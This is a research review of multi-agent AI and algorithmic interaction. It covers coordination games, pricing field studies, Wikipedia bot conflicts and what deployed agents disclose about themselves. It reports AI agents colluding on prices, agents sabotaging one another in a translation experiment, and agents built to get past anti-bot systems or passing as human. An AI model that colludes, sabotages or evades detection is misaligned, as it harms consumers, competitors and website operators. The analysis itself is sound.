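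Anthropic ran a pricing test in which three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

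Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker than for the private channel. Identical sellers in full competition would also end up charging the same price, very close to 10, so matching prices alone do not show collusion. Anthropic does not give the price the agents matched at. If it was well above 10, the agents did not need to know anything about each other except their prices to collude.

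### Games with unfamiliar partners

None of these tests compares how the same system performs with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Researchers have made that comparison for years using games, where a drop in the score shows how much worse a system does with an unfamiliar partner.

The best-known experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints, so good teams rely on conventions about what a hint implies. A program that practises only with copies of itself develops conventions that other players don't share.

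In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested older trained programs alongside programs written by current language models. Each language model had up to two hours to write, test and revise a program, which then played without further help. One of the partners was Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions used by human players and scores 21.05 when paired with itself.

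| Hanabi player | With itself | With a separate run of the same method | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training by self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, a 2021 method meant to avoid private conventions | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given Will-Hanabi's conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

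Self-play produced the best score in the first column and the worst in the last. Off-belief learning nearly eliminated the drop in score when separately trained copies played together, which is the field's usual test of readiness for strangers, but its players still scored about 5 with a bot from outside. A developer who relied on the usual test would have seen 23.76 and expected no trouble. The lowest averages are especially low because a game counts as zero if the team loses all its lives.

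When paired with unfamiliar partners, programs written by current language models lose far fewer points than agents trained by self-play. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks must work together, self-play agents scored 145 with their usual partner and −81 with a separately trained one. Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172 in the corresponding pairings. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, and the pairing of Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall.

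This success depended on the researchers' instructions, which were to write programs that would work with independently made partners. When the researchers asked instead for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. A more capable model can fit its program more closely to one partner, so greater capability alone does not make systems compatible. Chirra and colleagues also caution that models may coordinate partly because they learned from similar material, and that good scores in a game are not evidence of safe coordination in the real world.

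Some earlier results were less stark than the Hanabi scores. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites work in which agents that always won with copies of themselves never won with new teammates. In its own tests, though, agents with ordinary training did about as well with new teammates as agents that had practised with a changing set of partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed two language models scored between each model's scores with copies of itself, so mixing caused no extra loss.

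Partners in these games share a goal, but most of the parties a system meets in a market or on a road share only some of its interests. Melting Pot, an earlier series of tests, placed trained agents with unfamiliar partners in such situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that did the same with language-model agents. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners. The agents haggled over fruit, negotiated an alliance between villages and decided whether to join a strike.

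The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score theoretically possible. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

The contest had no matching runs with familiar partners, so these figures do not show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice phase, but the final phase changed the scenarios as well as the partners. The rankings are more informative. The agent rated highest in the main evaluation came last of six when the finalists and the baseline agent played one another, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the absolute scores reveal little about current agents.

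### What it helps to know about a partner

In a few experiments, researchers told agents either who their partner was or how it behaved, and the effects differed.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine small coordination problems. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which leaves the pair with a total of 5 if Bob then guesses correctly. She can also switch a lamp on or leave it off without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the lamp means. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way and always guesses, the pair averages zero points using the lamp.

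Gemini 3 Pro consistently lit the lamp for a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean a dog in one failed game with Gemini, and each model wrote in its reasoning that its own reading was the usual or natural one. A developer who tested Gemini only with Gemini would have found nothing wrong.

Hayler and colleagues then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy, which made the results worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It lit the lamp whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. The models behaved as if a copy would share their idea of the natural signal, but they had no consistent idea themselves.

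*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports better results from the same kind of information. When only two copies of a model played and knew they shared an identity, they mostly beat the score predicted for players who cannot coordinate. In larger teams with three possible actions, most models scored below that prediction. Knowing who the partner is seems to help in some games and mislead in others.

Information about how the partner behaves helped more clearly. As the table shows, a written description of Will-Hanabi's conventions raised Fable 5.1's score with that bot from 14.87 to 20.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 7.42 to 18.54. The description apparently has to fit the particular partner, because it changed the four models' scores by less than 1.5 points, up for two and down for two, when they played with different bots, which had learned from records of human games.

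Developers can also agree on a general rule without knowing which other agents theirs will meet. Hayler and colleagues told both players in a short text to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. In the cat and dog game, agents then consistently removed the wall and took the 5 points. The rule reduced failures in six of the nine problems for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The rule was a drawback where partners could have worked out a convention as they played, because agents kept choosing the safe option.

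### Add-ons judged one at a time

A single agent can also combine separately built parts. Many coding agents accept *skills*, add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes code. A skill's author cannot know which other skills a user will install, and security checks usually cover one skill at a time.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub. They listed what each skill could do, such as read files or send data over the internet, and defined ten combinations of abilities as potentially dangerous. On their own, 651 of the skills had none of these combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%) the two skills together had at least one of the combinations.

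Most of these alarms were false. The scanner searched for telltale words and code, so it sometimes recorded an ability that a skill only mentioned. Wang and colleagues had a person check 200 flagged cases with help from two language models, and estimated that 18.2% of the flagged combinations were real risks, with a plausible range of 11% to 27%. If the combinations found in one pair tend to be real or false together, roughly 4% of all pairs carry a real risk. This figure covers every pair that somebody could install, rather than the pairs people actually install.

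Wang and colleagues also tested whether a risky pair of skills made an agent more likely to do harm. They sent six models the same harmful request and changed only the skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The risky pair therefore did not raise compliance, though it did determine what an agent could do. Whether the agent would try depended on the request and the model.

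The author's inability to see a user's other skills is only part of the problem here, because the user's own software can list them all. Wang and colleagues built a checker that examines the whole installed set in less than a millisecond.

### Ignorance or conflict

In Anthropic's translation experiment, the agents did not know about one another and could not all succeed. Either condition alone might explain the sabotage, or both might have been necessary. Finding out requires four versions of the experiment, one for each combination of whether the agents know about one another and whether they can all succeed, with the same models, machines and permissions in each.

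| | Each agent translates a different part of the program | All translate the same program into different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Agents know nothing of one another | Sabotage here would show that ignorance is enough | Anthropic's experiment |
| Agents know who else is present and what each must do | Shows how much goes wrong anyway | Sabotage here would show that conflict is enough |

If sabotage became rare once agents with incompatible tasks knew about each other, ignorance would have to be part of the explanation. If it continued at the same rate, disclosure would do little in such cases. The experiment should measure how much sabotage took place, not just how each run ended, because a run that ends in a truce may have begun with one agent locking the other out. With 120 runs of each version, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 18 percentage points.

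Existing studies only partly fill the lower left cell. Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, with a common goal and a shared forum. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Anthropic describes abandoned work but no sabotage. This fits the idea that sabotage needs either ignorance or conflict, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

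Agents that know about each other and share a goal can still fail because they misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two copies of a model half of a maze map and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse this way than when one copy had both halves. In one conversation, one agent gave coordinates as row then column, and the other as column then row. Neither noticed at first, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same either way. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of identical agents averaged a total score of only 6.2% in the hardest setting.

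The same can happen on a road. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. One company had built and deployed both cars, so ignorance of a competitor's software cannot explain the hesitation.

Further versions of the experiment could vary what agents are told about each other. Some would learn only that other agents are present, some would also learn who owns them, and some would learn what tasks the others have. The game results suggest that knowing the others' tasks would help most. Another version should use models from different companies, because three copies of Claude may misread a situation in the same way, or make peace more easily than different models would. A version that informs only one agent would also be realistic, since one deployer may learn about a competitor that doesn't know about it.

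Even then, the informed agents would have an unrealistic advantage, because the experimenter chose every participant and wrote every task, so the list the agents received would be complete and accurate. Deployers in a real market would know only what others disclosed or what they could detect themselves, and no laboratory test of this design measures how much they would miss.

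## Finding hidden algorithms from outside: field studies

Outsiders can see Amazon sellers' prices, but not which sellers change them through Amazon's interface for repricing software. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tried to identify the algorithmic sellers from prices alone, which took four months of data and a lot of guesswork.

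### Amazon sellers whose prices move together

Chen and colleagues followed 837 best-selling Amazon products for twelve weeks in 2014 and 1,000 for six weeks in 2015, with 196 products in both groups. Their program recorded sellers' prices every 25 minutes. They chose that interval after a trial in which they checked five products every minute for three days. In the trial, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Amazon's servers can take up to 15 minutes to all show a new price, and the old one sometimes reappears in the meantime, so these delays can be mistaken for rapid price changes by sellers' algorithms. Chen and colleagues tested for this by opening their own seller account and changing some prices at known times.

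Chen and colleagues assumed that repricing software sets a price by reference to somebody else's. For each seller of each product, they compared the seller's price over time with three targets, which were the lowest price among the other sellers, the second lowest, and Amazon's own. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the same moments by either price gives the same order. They counted a seller as a candidate if its correlation with any target was at least 0.7 and statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05). They then dropped candidates that had changed the product's price fewer than 20 times, since a few matching changes could be a coincidence.

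This left 543 sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed the price of at least one product 20 times or more. Lowering the minimum to ten changes raises the count to 918, so the count depends heavily on a cut-off that Chen and colleagues picked from the bend of a curve.

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the 543 really used software, and the test can both flag sellers who don't use it and miss sellers who do. Suppose a shopkeeper changes a price by hand twice a week for twelve weeks, and a rival's software copies each change within minutes. The shopkeeper's price tracks the lowest rival price as closely as the rival's tracks the shopkeeper's, so the test flags both. Prices that fall together because the wholesale price is falling also correlate, even if no seller is watching another. The 5% condition does little to prevent these errors, because a correlation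 of 0.7 meets it for any listing observed for more than a few hours.

The test also misses software that sets prices from the seller's own sales or stock, as in the demand models described earlier. Chen and colleagues did not test for sellers matching the average price, an option in the popular repricing program Sellery, because they thought few sellers would want it. The test would have flagged Eisen's two booksellers after twenty days of daily price changes, but Chen and colleagues studied only best-sellers, so they would not have looked at an out-of-print biology text.

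Chen and colleagues published their code, their data and the list of sellers they had flagged, so Amazon could compare the list with its own records. Anyone without those records can only suspect that the flagged sellers used algorithms.

Sellers suspected of using algorithms mostly behaved unremarkably. Of those tracking the lowest price, 70% stayed within $1 of it. One seller was willing to go as low as $12 but usually charged up to 40% more because its rivals also charged more. On one product, Amazon itself seemed to follow a rule of matching the lowest competing price when that price was above about $9 and charging slightly more when it was below.

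Prices also changed more often where flagged sellers were present. The price that Amazon shows by default never changed for 20% of products without a flagged seller, compared with 2% of products with one. The comparison is partly circular, since a seller had to make at least 20 price changes to be flagged.

Chen and colleagues saw no runaway prices or price fixing in their data, which is some evidence that loops like the one behind the $23.7 million book are rare. But best-sellers are a poor place to look for such loops because popular products have many sellers, and even one more seller might have stopped the booksellers' loop.

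### German petrol stations before and after

The Amazon study cannot show how the software affected prices, because it did not compare the same sellers before and after they installed it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) found a way to make that comparison for German petrol stations, although they too had no record of who had adopted pricing software. They noted that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available.

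Trade publications reported that pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose software many of them adopted. Germany also publishes stations' prices through a government transparency unit. But there was no public record of which stations had adopted the software, or when.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred this from changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the four authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same title:

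1. For each station, they measured four kinds of behaviour that software should alter: how many times a day the price changed, how fast it responded to competitors' changes, how strongly it reacted to shocks in the crude oil price, and how strongly it reacted to local weather.
2. For each of the four, they looked for the week that best split the station's history into a "before" and an "after". They tried every week as the dividing line and kept the one with the highest F-statistic, a measure of how much better two separate patterns fit the data than one.
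3. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of its four weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this condition. That is weak evidence by itself, because every series has a week that splits it best, even if nothing changed. If four dates were scattered at random over three years, two would fall within four weeks of each other about 27% of the time, though this rate would be lower if the researchers first screened out weak breaks. The timing is better evidence, because most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software, and random breaks would have been spread over the whole period.

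Next, the researchers had to separate the effect of the software from other differences between the stations that bought it and those that didn't. A well-run station might both install new software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the brand's decision in place of the station's own. Brand headquarters had helped stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and probably did so again. Outsiders couldn't see that help either, so the researchers estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software. They then measured how margins changed with the part of adoption that the brand explained. This method works only if the brand's help affected margins only through the software. If a brand changed its general pricing policy in the same months, the result would be distorted.

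By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. A margin is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel, so pump prices rose by much less than 15%. The increase was measurable only at stations with competitors in their local market.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than where none did, so a station that had kept 10 cents a litre would keep nearly 14.

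These contrasts are the strongest part of the study. If the software simply predicted demand better, a station with no rivals should have profited too, and so should the only adopter in a duopoly. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases did not change. A station that expects its rivals to match a price cut immediately has little reason to make one, since it will not attract many customers before they do.

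It is less certain that this amounts to collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) used frequent price observations to document online retailers' pricing technology. They also built a model in which simple algorithms that respond to rivals can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, without any scheme of reward and punishment. Drivers pay more either way, but a competition authority might have to treat collusion differently.

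The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated an average increase of 9%, and of 28% in duopolies where both stations adopted. The later estimates are much higher, although the pattern across markets stayed the same.

The researchers still could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If two competitors rent the same software, the supplier may be able to combine their data and coordinate their prices, whereas different programs may each have learned separately that price cuts are unprofitable. Clark and Ershov recommended that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol pricing software to find out. They stressed that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand.

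Germany's public price data made the study possible, but they also let each station's software watch its competitors almost perfectly.

### More data, but still no list of adopters

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), a more recent study of Amazon, collected data from April 2024 to April 2025. Every three hours, a program entered 2,382 popular search terms and recorded the first page of results, making more than 19,000 requests a day. The data include prices, ratings, delivery details, and each product's position among the paid and unpaid results. The researchers added search volumes and suggested advertising bids from Jungle Scout, a company that sells data to Amazon sellers.

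The researchers wanted to test a prediction that contradicts the German result. In their model, when shoppers find it hard to search, algorithms that set both prices and advertising bids can lower prices, which benefits both sellers and consumers. They describe their evidence as correlational and caution against reading it as fully causal.

The listed data do not show whether a seller uses an algorithm. The program collected roughly what a shopper would see, as Chen and colleagues' program had a decade earlier. More frequent searches and more products can make a correlation more precise, but they do not let researchers observe a seller's software.

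### Wikipedia, where bots need permission

On Wikipedia, bots have owners, labels and public records. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the rules for bots on the English edition. Before a bot may edit articles, its operator has to apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of bot developers and other editors that has existed in some form since 2004. Each application covers one well-defined task. The operator has to answer other editors' objections, both before and after approval, or risk losing permission. The bot normally has its own account and must leave a short summary of its task with each edit. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its task. Dozens of other language editions have similar procedures.

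Even with these records, it is easy to misunderstand what bots are doing to one another. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over the site's first ten years. In a revert, one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years, typically at intervals of about a month. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this happened because people created and ran bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

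The researchers also pointed out that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts than of people's, but they still interpreted the reverts as disagreement. In an interview in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, called the antagonism surprising because the bots all follow the same rules and have the same goal.

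Geiger and Halfaker objected that most of these reverts were not disagreements. Suppose an editor renames the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updates an old address that leads to it. Months later another editor changes the name back, and a second bot updates the address again. The second bot has now reverted the first, although both run the same code and work correctly. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots. These were links between language editions that a new central database had made unnecessary, and the approvals group had agreed to their removal beforehand.

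Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article, from seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. Updating redirected addresses and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of these reverts. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

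These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted the purpose of each type of bot. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. That helped them understand the records, but it is also a reason to check their conclusion without relying on their judgement, and their published counts make this possible. Suppose we count as a fight every case in which the same two bots clashed more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its reversal. That gives 30,642 reverts, which is still only 5.5% of the total.

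The two studies also cover different years. The data of Tsvetkova and colleagues end before the 2013 clean-up, and about 41% of the reverts that Geiger and Halfaker found in English articles happened that year. If 2013 is left out entirely, the fights that Geiger and Halfaker identified would make up at most 2.3% of the English total. Routine work therefore explains most reverts with or without 2013, and Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of theirs to bots that maintained links between languages.

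### What approval did not prevent

Some of the fights were real, and they happened between bots with known owners, stated tasks and public logs. Geiger and Halfaker describe several.

| Bots | What went wrong | How long it took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them | April 2010 to October 2012 | Somebody raised it on a discussion page and the developer fixed it |
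| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator gave Cydebot a new category name but left an old instruction in place for RussBot | A short series of reverts in 2009 | RussBot's developer removed the old instruction and wrote to Cydebot's developer |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | A bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT kept repairing | 396 reverts on 15 pages in 2016, including 41 on one page in four days | The developer switched Cyberbot II off, fixed it and restarted it |
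| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | The owners disagreed about which links belonged in an index of mathematics articles | Two months of debate, running to 17,500 words | The owners agreed to keep separate lists |

Mathbot and FrescoBot are a clear example of an algorithmic collision. Each did a reasonable job, and their developers had no fundamental disagreement. Yet the two programs went through 41 rounds before anyone stepped in. The labels and logs needed to spot the problem were public for more than two years, but somebody still had to look at them.

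Once people noticed a conflict, knowing who owned the other bot helped a great deal. RussBot's developer could write directly to Cydebot's, whereas an Amazon seller caught in a pricing loop may not even know that the other side is a program. Among the conflicts they examined, Geiger and Halfaker found none that Wikipedia's editors had not already identified and resolved. The argument over the mathematics index still took two months to settle, even though the owners knew whose bots were involved, because they wanted different things.

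A bot's label describes its intended task, which may differ from what the bot is doing. Cyberbot II labelled its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting parts of references, because its developer had written the edit summaries for a program that worked. Labels are therefore least reliable when a bot malfunctions, which is when other owners most need to know what it is doing.

The list of bots was also incomplete. Tsvetkova and colleagues started with 6,627 suspected bot accounts, mostly chosen by name, and ended with 1,549 that they could link to an owner. Most of the accounts they had to check by hand belonged to vandals or ordinary editors. Geiger and Halfaker, who covered all language editions and later years, found 6,522 current and former bots. They had to combine several sources, because administrators often remove the "bot" flag from inactive accounts and Wikipedia's software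 kept no history of removals before November 2011. Some approved bots never received the flag, since it hides a bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot loses its approval and flag after two years in which neither it nor its operator has been active. This keeps the list current, but the list may then omit bots that were running at the time of an old incident.

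In a smaller follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, two students, Newcomb and Mangane, studied four busy bots during the first three weeks of January 2019. They found no conflict between bots, but found that RonBot had wrongly added many American footballers to a list of players with no declared position. Approval had not prevented this mistake, but editors noticed it, knew where to report it, and did so. The operator seems to have started repairs two or three days later.

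None of these studies measures how many conflicts approval prevented. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that stronger approval procedures may have contributed to a decline in conflict, but the move to a central database happened over the same period and removed much of the work that bots were undoing. Comparing language editions before and after each introduced an approval group would be a better test. It is also unclear how far the results apply where owners compete, since a Wikipedia bot's owner usually gains nothing by hiding the bot or letting a conflict continue.

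### Intent, and what owners would have done

Field data can show that algorithms are probably present and that their prices move together. A before-and-after comparison like the German one can also provide evidence that adopting the software raised margins. Field data are much weaker evidence of what anyone intended. Geiger and Halfaker could read the discussions in which Wikipedia bot owners explained themselves, but the petrol researchers had no such record. If a station instantly matches every price cut, its owner may want to discourage competition or may have bought the software to avoid being undercut, or the program may have learned to do this without the owner knowing. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets to see how they respond to a price cut, but that requires access to the program.

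The data also cannot show how owners would have acted if they had known more. Mathbot's developer fixed the link problem after hearing about it, which suggests that ignorance had kept that fight going. Petrol station owners, by contrast, profit from the outcome. The German study does not show whether they knew that the station across the road had installed software, or whether knowing would have changed what they did. An authority running the census Clark and Ershov propose could test the effect of knowing by telling randomly chosen owners what their competitors use. But since margins rose only where every station had adopted, an owner who learned that all the others had the software would have a good reason to buy it too.

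## What deployed AI agents reveal about themselves

Developers of AI agents often publish documentation, a source that the researchers studying German petrol stations lacked. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched this material to find out what 30 prominent agents reveal about themselves, including whether a website could recognise them.

### Thirty agents, 45 fields each

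Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products from 95 candidates. Each had to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and be able to change things outside the conversation. It also had to be open to the public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills, and to have either a large following or a major developer. The 30 were 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or device (such as Perplexity's Comet), and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio).

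Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, a total of 1,350, using public information up to 31 December 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on 4 agents. The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent.

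For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default of disclosing to users or third parties that they are AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing their AI nature by default, which goes further than the evidence, because some of the 21 may disclose it in practice. Only testing could settle that. Still, nobody dealing with one of these agents can count on being told. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so agents built on the same platform may identify themselves at one company and not at another.

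### How a website recognises a visitor

A program that requests a web page normally sends a *user-agent string*, a short line of text that names the program, such as a particular version of Chrome. The sender can put anything in this line. The website also sees an IP address, which indicates the network the request came from and is harder to fake. If a developer publishes its agent's string and range of addresses, a website can check whether a request with that string came from one of those addresses.

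Developers publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges for only 7 of the 30 agents. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 that also signs its requests cryptographically. Six agents use Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses, so their requests resemble a person's. At least 17 agents are in neither group.

An agent can look human even if nobody tries to disguise it. If it runs in a browser on its user's own computer, it will usually send that browser's user-agent string from the user's IP address. The developer of Browser Use, by contrast, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

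Websites can also publish a file called *robots.txt*, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The file does not block anyone, and it was meant for crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk for purposes such as web search. The developers of 6 of the 30 agents state that their crawlers respect it. For 16 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, or how the agent gets access to websites.

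Some developers argue that robots.txt should not apply to an agent acting for a user. Perplexity compares its assistant to a human assistant who fetches a page on request. The comparison is reasonable for reading a single page, but it does not help a shop that needs to know whether a person or a program is placing an order.

Published policies are also only partly reliable. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for two of its programs, but the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to evade blocks. The sample entry for Claude Code in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists three names that Anthropic's web programs use and Anthropic's statement that they respect robots.txt. It also mentions reports of very heavy crawling, some of which appeared to ignore websites' preferences until new rules took effect. Anthropic did not publish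 fixed addresses for these programs, so websites could not easily tell them from other programs using the same names.

In a University of Cambridge press release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Staufer said that website operators could no longer distinguish between human visitors, legitimate agents and scraping bots. The Index supports the narrower claim that a website can confirm that a visitor is one of the seven agents with published details, but cannot conclude that any other visitor is human.

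### Missing safety information

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including safeguards, outside testing and known incidents. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries had no public information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's risks and tests. For the others, any such report covered only the underlying model.

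Several counts in the press release differ from those in the paper.

| | Paper | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with no public information, out of 1,350 | 227 | 198 |
| Safety fields missing, business platforms | 66% | 63% |
| Safety fields missing, browser agents | 60% | 64% |
| Safety fields missing, chat products | 44% | 43% |
| Agents with known security incidents or concerns | 8 | 5 |

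The paper's safety figures are more credible. Its counts of missing fields for the three groups, 69 of 104, 24 of 40 and 42 of 96, add up to 135. The press release's 64% is impossible for five browser agents with eight fields each, since 25 missing fields out of 40 is 62.5% and 26 is 65%. Business platforms have the largest share of missing safety information in the paper, but browser agents have the largest in the press release.

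Even if developers filled in all 45 fields, a deployer would not learn which agents its system will meet. None of the fields covers how many copies of an agent are running, where they are running, or whether anyone has tested it with other owners' agents.

The Index also describes products rather than the agents that businesses build with them. Nine of the 13 business platforms let customers choose the underlying model, so knowing which platforms two shops use may not be enough to tell whether their agents run on the same model. Most of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which fits Reid and colleagues' expectation that many deployers' agents share blind spots.

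### Counting tools instead of agents

Researchers can also study agents from outside by looking at the tools available to them. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to read a calendar, send an email or make a payment. Developers often package tools in small programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025 there were about 4,888 tools.

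Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. This second change makes agents harder to study from outside, because an agent with a browser tool could be doing almost anything, while a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose.

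The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew about 36-fold, so the increase does not show that developers were shifting toward payments. About two thirds of all tools were for software development and other IT work.

AI systems now help build many of these servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted any server with at least one trace of AI assistance, such as a coding agent named as co-author or a configuration file for such an agent, so the 62% includes servers that people wrote mostly themselves. The method also misses AI help that left no trace, and part of the rise could reflect coding agents labelling their work more often.

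The study measures what developers publish and download better than it measures what agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, about a fifth, to download figures, and a download does not show that an agent used the tool. The study does not cover private tools. Stein also warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

### The owners behind 1.5 million accounts

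Counting accounts can be even more misleading. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, attracted wide attention at the end of January 2026 and advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each.

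Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, so people could post while posing as agents. Anyone could also register millions of agents with a simple script. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio alone does not prove that conclusion. Someone who owns 88 agents may let them all post without supervision, and the figures do not show how many posts people wrote. The average also does not show how ownership was distributed, since a few people might have registered most of the accounts. Many accounts may never have been active. The estimate does show that the 1.5 million accounts had far fewer than 1.5 million independent owners.

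Outsiders learned even this much only through a security flaw, which Moltbook's team fixed with Wiz's help by 1 February.

### What financial authorities can observe

Unlike Wiz or Stein, financial supervisors can require firms to answer questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes the results.

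A large majority of the authorities collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more than once a year. That is slow given how quickly the technology changes. By Stein's figures, AI-assisted tool servers went from rare to the majority of new tool servers in 13 months.

The answers are also hard to compare, because a firm that buys a model and modifies it may report it as its own or as a third party's. This makes it difficult to work out how many firms depend on the same model, which the FSB suggests as one indicator of whether AI might lead firms to trade alike. Few authorities collected any data on that risk.

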